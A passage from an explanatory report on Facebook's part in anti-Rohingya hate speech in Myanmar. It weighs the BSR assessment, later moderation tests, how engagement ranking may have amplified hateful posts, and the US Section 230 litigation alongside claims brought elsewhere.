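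Zuckerberg apologised by email from his personal account (Roose and Mozur, *Zuckerberg Was Called Out Over Myanmar Violence. Here's His Apology*, 2018). He also acknowledged that Facebook had taken three days to act after the groups reported the messages (BusinessLIVE, *Myanmar activists get Mark Zuckerberg's attention in fight against Facebook hate speech*, 2018). In a reply printed by The New York Times, the groups thanked him but said his planned improvements were "nowhere near enough" to give people in Myanmar the same care as users in the United States or Europe.

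### BSR's assessment and Facebook's admission

The following month BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a San Francisco non-profit consultancy, began assessing Facebook's effects on human rights in Myanmar. Facebook commissioned and paid for the work and commented on the report before publication, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR staff reviewed company documents, interviewed Facebook employees and consulted about 60 people in Myanmar, including activists, officials and businesspeople. They visited the country twice, once to take part in discussions Facebook had organised.

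BSR found that Facebook had greatly widened free expression in Myanmar but had also become "a useful platform for those seeking to incite violence". Most of the people BSR consulted thought Facebook's rules were adequate and wanted the company to enforce them. One said the company took real action only after the open letter. BSR cautioned that nobody fully understood how posts related to offline harm, and warned against overestimating Facebook's link to the abuses.

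BSR's most contestable finding was that Facebook was only linked to the risks from hate speech, because the harm came from users who broke its rules. BSR based this on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which distinguish between companies that cause harm, companies that contribute to it, and companies whose products or services are merely linked to it. Companies that cause or contribute to harm should help provide a remedy for the victims, while those only linked to it should still use their influence to reduce it but need not provide a remedy.

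That reasoning applies best to a company that enforces its rules but sometimes misses violations. Facebook chose how many Burmese speakers to employ, and by 2017 it had received four years of warnings about hatred of Muslims on its platform in Myanmar. Those choices arguably contributed to the harm, as Amnesty International concluded in 2022.

BSR's assessment concentrated on future risks and did not audit Facebook or judge how well its policies worked in practice. It therefore did not investigate who inside the company had received the warnings of 2013 to 2017 and decided what to do about them. It also did not measure how hate speech spread, though BSR recommended that Facebook do so.

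Its other recommendations included a company-wide human rights policy, a stricter approach to misinformation that could lead to violence, regular enforcement figures for Myanmar, and preparations for the 2020 election. BSR did not ask Facebook to compensate anyone, but it did want the company to preserve removed posts as evidence and eventually place a few staff in the country. It advised delaying the staff placements because the military might retaliate for the August 2018 bans.

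News outlets treated the report as a confession. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), which calls the report "anodyne", suggests that this was partly because of the note Facebook released with it. That note, Warofka's *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), said that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to prevent people from using the platform to incite offline violence. Facebook had already said in August, the day after "Hatebook" appeared, that it had been "too slow", according to NDTV's *Facebook says it was too slow to fight hate speech in Myanmar*.

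### How well the repairs worked

By November 2018 Facebook had 99 native speakers of Myanmar's languages reviewing posts. It had stopped offering Zawgyi as an interface option to new users and was working on software to convert text between Zawgyi and Unicode. In July it had also widened its rules to cover misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence, and the new rules would have applied to the chain letters.

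Warofka also reported that Facebook had acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar between July and September 2018. The company had found 63 percent of these before any user reported them, up from 13 percent in the last quarter of 2017. This was an improvement on waiting for complaints, but the percentage covers only posts that Facebook acted on, so it doesn't show how many hateful posts stayed up. Reuters found its 1,000 surviving examples in the middle of the July to September quarter. Michael Lwin, co-founder of the Yangon company Koe Koe Tech, dismissed Facebook's approach as "damage control" in Devex's *Why Facebook needs more than technical fixes in Myanmar and beyond*.

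In March 2022, the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook by submitting eight adverts in Burmese containing hate speech against the Rohingya, drawn from examples that UN investigators had recorded. Facebook approved all eight, and Global Witness withdrew them before they could run. Rónán Lee, a scholar of the Rohingya genocide, called the result "a clear sign that Facebook has not changed" (quoted in Lee (2022), *Kill more*).

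The result is informative even with only eight adverts, because if Facebook's checks had an independent 50% chance of catching each one, all eight would get through in only about one in 256 such tests. The test covered advert approval, however, and Facebook may handle ordinary posts differently.

The best recent evidence on ordinary posts is Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). Between August 2025 and July 2026, the group identified 232 public Facebook posts that it judged serious enough for international human rights law to permit or require restrictions. It monitored each post for a month, then used ordinary accounts inside Myanmar to report those still up, and appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report.

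| Stage | Posts removed at this stage | Posts still up |
|---|---|---|
| One month without action by the group | 132 | 100 (43%) |
| After its reports | 3 | 97 (42%) |
| After its appeals | 13 | 84 (36%) |

More than half of the posts targeted the Rohingya. Only about 1 percent explicitly incited imminent physical harm, while three-quarters contained slurs or mockery and 61 percent accused a whole group of being criminals or terrorists.

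Facebook rejected most of Human Rights Myanmar's reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the group sent them, and most of its appeals after exactly 156 hours. Successful reports and appeals showed no such pattern. The group suspects that the system may automatically reject reports that have waited too long, but acknowledges that processing in batches could produce the same pattern.

The group found its posts through keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and tips from other organisations, so the percentages do not describe all hate speech in Myanmar. The sample omits posts that Facebook removed before the group could find them, which makes moderation look worse than it was. But users may have deleted some of the 132 posts that disappeared in the first month, which would make moderation look better than it was. The group also left out the most dangerous posts, which it reported immediately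 for safety reasons. It reported only posts that were still up after a month, presumably the harder cases, so the 3 percent success rate may understate how often reports succeed in general.

Facebook's reviewers may also have understood some of these posts and decided to leave them up. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced a policy of "more speech and fewer mistakes", under which automated systems would concentrate on illegal and severe violations. Worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. Facebook published separate figures for Myanmar in 2018, but Meta now reports only global totals, so outsiders cannot tell how far removals fell there.

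## Whether Facebook's ranking spread the hatred, and whether Meta is liable

A hateful post does little damage if hardly anyone sees it, even if reviewers leave it up for years. Facebook's software chooses which posts each user sees first, and critics say this ranking gave hatred of the Rohingya a larger audience than the people posting it could have found by themselves. Rohingya refugees have sued Meta in the United States on that theory.

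### How engagement ranking works

When a user opens Facebook, the software gathers posts from the user's friends, pages and groups, and adds some from accounts the user does not follow. For each post, it estimates how likely the user is to like it, comment on it or share it, based on what the user and similar people have done before. It multiplies each probability by a weight Facebook has set for that kind of reaction, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

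The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled on the US lawsuit in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). In that ruling, Judge Ryan Nelson imagines a user who posts a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and a false story about Rohingya plotting to harm Buddhists. Suppose the software could show both posts to two people, one who likes to argue about politics and one who mostly reads about food. The numbers below are invented, including the weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a comment and 20 for a share.

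| Reader and post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguer, recipe | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Arguer, rumour | 10% | 5% | 4% | 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.4 |
| Cook, recipe | 40% | 4% | 3% | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
| Cook, rumour | 2% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.02 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.32 |

The arguer is twice as likely to like the recipe as the rumour, but sees the rumour first because comments and shares count for more than likes. A comment calling the rumour a lie raises its score as much as a comment supporting it. The cook sees the recipe first, so this kind of ranking does not push hatred at everyone equally. How much it promotes hatred depends on how people behave and on the weights the company picks. Each share also brings the rumour to more people, whose reactions affect later predictions.

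Facebook changed how much weight its ranking gave to different kinds of engagement over time, so any claim about 2017 should rest on the weights used that year. Merrill and Oremus reported in The Washington Post in 2021, using leaked documents, that from 2017 the company counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. A better-known redesign, which favoured "meaningful social interactions" such as comments between friends, came in January 2018, after most of the Rohingya had fled, so it cannot help explain the violence of 2017.

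Amplification is the extra reach that a post gets from this software. Measuring it requires comparing the audience a post had with the audience it would have had under another system, such as one that showed the newest posts first. Facebook could do this by giving some randomly chosen users a different feed. Outsiders usually cannot see how many people viewed a post, and Human Rights Myanmar gave up trying to measure amplification in its 2026 study because it lacked platform data. The IIMM's study of military pages counted posts, so it cannot show how much of the pages' audience came from ranking.

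### The evidence that Facebook amplified hatred in Myanmar

Amnesty International made the fullest case against Facebook's algorithms in its 2022 investigation, *Myanmar: The social atrocity*. Amnesty argued that Meta makes money by keeping people on its platforms and showing them adverts, that its algorithms therefore favour posts that provoke reactions, and that hateful posts provoke many. It concluded that the algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" incitement against the Rohingya and substantially increased the risk of mass violence.

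Amnesty interviewed Rohingya refugees about what they had seen on Facebook before they fled Myanmar. Their accounts are good evidence that hateful posts were common. But users usually cannot know whether Facebook's ranking promoted a post they remember, or whether they would have seen it anyway because a friend shared it.

Amnesty's account of how the software worked relied mainly on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021. In 2016, Facebook staff researching groups in Germany attributed 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups to the company's own recommendation tools. In August 2019, two years after the clearance operations began in 2017, staff writing about Facebook worldwide said that recommendations and "optimizing for engagement" were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform.

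The leaked material also included one direct measurement from Myanmar, a 2020 analysis by Facebook staff of a video featuring Wirathu, whom the company had banned two years earlier. More than 70 percent of the video's views had come from "chaining", in which Facebook suggests another video to someone who has just watched one, so most viewers had not gone looking for Wirathu. This is the clearest evidence that Facebook's software spread anti-Muslim preaching in Myanmar, but it concerns a single video examined three years after the 2017 violence, and video suggestions may have worked differently from the ranking of ordinary posts.

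None of these documents measures amplification in Myanmar before August 2017. Amnesty inferred its conclusion about that period from how the software worked elsewhere and later. The inference is reasonable, because Facebook ranked posts by expected engagement across the platform and there is no sign that it made an exception for Myanmar. Ranking therefore probably gave some anti-Rohingya posts extra reach in 2017, but this evidence doesn't show whether the increase was small or large.

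Hogan and Safi reported in The Guardian in April 2018 that Raymond Serrato, a social media analyst, had examined about 15,000 posts from a Facebook group of Ma Ba Tha supporters with 55,000 members. The posts began in June 2016, and interactions tripled on 24 and 25 August 2017. A hostile audience therefore became much more active just as the clearance operations began. However, the ARSA attacks happened at the same time and would have set nationalists talking on any platform. Serrato also counted reactions inside a group that people had chosen to join, so his data cannot show how much of the increase came from Facebook's ranking and how much from the members' own interest.

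Global Witness tested Facebook's recommendations directly in *Algorithm of harm* (2021). In March 2021, a few weeks after the coup, its researchers opened a new account, searched for the Burmese word for the Tatmadaw and liked a military fan page. Facebook then suggested similar pages, several of which carried posts that incited violence or broke other company rules. Because the account had no earlier history, the suggestions must have resulted from the search and the like. The test shows that Facebook was still recommending such pages after it had banned the Tatmadaw. It offers little evidence about users who had shown no interest in the military, and none about how many people accepted the suggestions. The posts also mostly concerned opponents of the coup, not the Rohingya.

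The military may not have needed amplification to reach a large audience. The pages that Facebook removed in August 2018 already had millions of followers, who would also have been shown the posts in a chronological feed. But recommendations may have helped those pages gain their followers, in which case even ordinary views by followers would be partly due to Facebook's software. Meta's records of how each follower found a page could show whether this happened.

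### Did the posts cause violence?

Many accounts of Facebook's role rest on a remark by Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN Fact-Finding Mission. In March 2018 he told reporters in Geneva that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, and that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook. The mission had not yet finished its work, and he was talking about public hostility as well as violence.

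The mission's written report, published that August, is more guarded than Darusman's phrase. In it, the mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response "slow and ineffective". In its longer findings, the mission had no doubt that hate speech, on Facebook and elsewhere, had raised tension and made people more receptive to incitement. But it left open how far posts had led to actual discrimination and violence, and called for an independent and thorough examination of that question. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar.

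There is a strong case that the violence would have happened without Facebook. The mass flights of 1978 and the early 1990s and the Citizenship Law of 1982 all predate Facebook. In 2017 the army flew extra troops into Rakhine about two weeks before the ARSA attacks. Its soldiers then burned villages across a wide area, and their commanders did not need Facebook to give them orders. If Min Aung Hlaing and his officers had already decided on the campaign, removing every hateful post that August would probably not have stopped it.

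Those who blame Facebook reply that it can have contributed to the violence without being the only cause. In California, where the refugees sued, a defendant's conduct counts as a cause in a negligence case if it was a substantial factor in the harm, and several people or companies can each meet that test. Facebook could also have contributed without influencing the generals. Local civilians joined soldiers in some of the attacks, and years of posts about Muslim terrorists may have made them more willing to join in. Elsewhere in the country, the same posts may have persuaded people to support the campaign or keep quiet about it, making it easier for the military to carry out.

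This reply is convincing, but it shows only that Facebook plausibly contributed to the violence, especially violence by civilians. Researchers would still have to show that it did. A correlation between seeing the posts and joining a mob would be weak evidence, because people who already hated the Rohingya would be more likely to do both. To blame the ranking in particular, researchers would also need to know how many views of the posts it added.

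### The US class action

In December 2021 a Rohingya refugee, identified in court only as Jane Doe, sued Meta in California for "at least $150 billion" on behalf of herself and other refugees. A second woman later joined her. Their lawyers described Facebook as a defective product and accused the company of negligence. They later added claims of negligent design and of aiding and abetting wrongs by others.

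District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case because the women had sued after the two-year time limit. At the appeal hearing in December 2024, the judges seemed unpersuaded by Meta's defence of that decision. Atkins (2024) reported in *Meta Genocide Defense Spurs 'Yeah Right' From 9th Circ* that they doubted women fleeing genocide could realistically have investigated Facebook's role and called a lawyer. One judge called Meta's argument "silly". But on 28 April 2026 the three judges unanimously upheld the dismissal on different grounds, without deciding whether the women had sued too late.

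They relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which says that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. In the Ninth Circuit, a defendant is immune if it meets three conditions:

- It provides an interactive computer service, which both sides agreed Meta does.
- The claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker.
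- Somebody else provided the information at issue.

The plaintiffs tried to avoid the publisher condition by attacking Facebook's design. They said that likes, shares and comments rewarded users for extreme posts, which the algorithm then boosted. The Ninth Circuit had allowed a similar design claim in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The filter allegedly encouraged young people to drive dangerously, whatever anyone posted. In the Rohingya case, the Ninth Circuit panel held that the claim was different because the harm depended on what Facebook users had written. Under the court's decision in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), recommending other people's posts is also part of publishing them.

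Under the last condition, a company can lose its immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The judges found that Facebook had not done so. It gave users an empty box to write in, and the complaint did not plausibly allege that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other popular posts. The plaintiffs' own theory weakened their case, because they argued that Facebook had spread hatred by promoting whatever drew a reaction, without needing to favor hateful posts, and the court regards that kind of ranking as neutral.

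The plaintiffs also asked the judges to apply Myanmar's law, which has no equivalent immunity. Their legal expert found no Myanmar case about a social media company, and the panel concluded that the country's interest in protecting its people online had too little basis in its law.

The Rohingya plaintiffs' argument about Facebook's English-only reporting menus might have survived, because the Ninth Circuit had ruled in a 2025 case against Twitter that Section 230 does not necessarily protect a company from claims about a faulty reporting system. The plaintiffs had raised the menus in their complaint, but their lawyers mentioned them only once in their opening appeal brief and did not defend the argument against Section 230 in their reply, so the judges treated it as forfeited. The forfeiture's importance became clearer in November 2026, when a different Ninth Circuit panel, in *Doe v. Facebook,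 Inc*, let a sex-trafficking victim's claim about Meta's reporting tools go ahead while rejecting her claims about its recommendations. A Rohingya plaintiff with a similar claim would still have had to prove that Burmese menus would have prevented some of the harm.

At this stage of a lawsuit, judges must assume that the plaintiffs' plausible allegations are true. The ruling therefore does not clear Facebook of spreading the hatred, and the judges heard no evidence about whether it did.

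### Three judges against their own precedent

All three judges thought that earlier Ninth Circuit decisions had interpreted Section 230 too broadly. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, wrote that a publisher traditionally decides whether to print, withdraw or change something. In her view, a company that recommends a post adds a message of its own, for which it should be responsible. Without the precedents, she would have ruled that Section 230 did not bar the Rohingya claims, and she urged a larger panel to reconsider those precedents.

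Berzon relied partly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court described platforms' choices about how to arrange posts as expression protected by the First Amendment. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia drew the same conclusion from *Moody* as she did in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). It let a mother sue over "Blackout Challenge" videos that TikTok had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting the challenge. The judges reasoned that if recommendations are the platform's own speech, then nobody else provided them and Section 230 does not apply.

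Nelson agreed that the court's precedent was wrong, but wrote that "this is not the case to correct our precedent". He wanted a case about an algorithm tailored to each user, and he understood this one to be about a simple system from 2009 that boosted posts by total engagement. Berzon pointed out that the complaint also described recommendations based on users' interests. Her argument seems stronger, because Facebook engineers explained publicly in 2010 that the feed took account of each user's ties to the person posting, and by 2017 the system was far more personalized. Nelson also doubted that Facebook is legally a "product", so he expected the product claims to fail even without Section 230.

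Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, criticizes the judges' comments in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, a blog post on the ruling. He argues that the judges could have dealt with the time limit alone, but instead asked for extra briefs on Section 230 and then complained about the result it produced. He also thinks they misunderstand publishing. Editors promote stories by putting them on the front page, and book publishers advertise their books, so he considers recommendation by software ordinary publishing. He adds that *Moody* never mentioned Section 230.

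Goldman's procedural complaint is partly fair. Meta had raised Section 230 in the lower court, and appeal judges may uphold a decision for a reason the first judge did not use, so the panel could consider it. But he is right that the time-limit ruling still stands, and that even without Section 230 the plaintiffs' case would still be barred unless they overturned that ruling. The judges' questions in 2024 suggest the plaintiffs might have succeeded in doing so.

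In May 2026 the plaintiffs asked for a rehearing before 11 judges, arguing that Section 230 should not protect companies that recommend "dangerous third-party content to susceptible users", according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reported in June that Meta opposed the request. On 3 November the panel in the sex-trafficking case cited the April opinion without indicating that the court had set it aside, so the plaintiffs had probably not won a rehearing by then.

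The Supreme Court may get to the question first through another case. Nevada is suing Meta over features that allegedly addict children, and the state's highest court ruled that Section 230 does not cover "content-neutral design features". Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in August, asks the justices to overturn that ruling and protect decisions about how to present other people's posts. If Meta won on those terms, the Rohingya plaintiffs' theory would be very hard to revive anywhere in the United States.

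### Claims outside the American courts

In December 2021 lawyers in London also wrote to Facebook's British office to announce a claim on behalf of Rohingya living outside the United States. The letter gave notice of a lawsuit but did not start one, and there is no known English ruling on the claim. English law gives companies that host other people's posts less protection than Section 230 does, because a host can lose its protection once it knows about unlawful material and fails to remove it. The warnings Facebook received from 2013 onwards could therefore matter more in London than they did in California.

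Rohingya youth groups in the Bangladeshi camps asked Facebook to pay for a $1 million education project. The company refused in February 2021, saying it did not directly engage in philanthropic activities. That December the groups filed a complaint in Ireland, where Facebook has its European headquarters, under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Each participating government runs a contact point that can offer mediation and publish recommendations but cannot order a company to pay. By September 2022 the complaint was before the American contact point, according to Amnesty. No settlement is publicly known.

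In January 2025 Maung Sawyeddollah, a Rohingya activist who fled Myanmar in 2017, filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission with help from Amnesty and two legal groups. They accuse Meta of misleading investors about its role in the atrocities and the risks of its algorithms. This approach avoids Section 230 because it concerns what Meta itself told shareholders. The commission does not normally disclose whether it is investigating a complaint. Any penalty would be for deceiving investors and would not by itself compensate the Rohingya.
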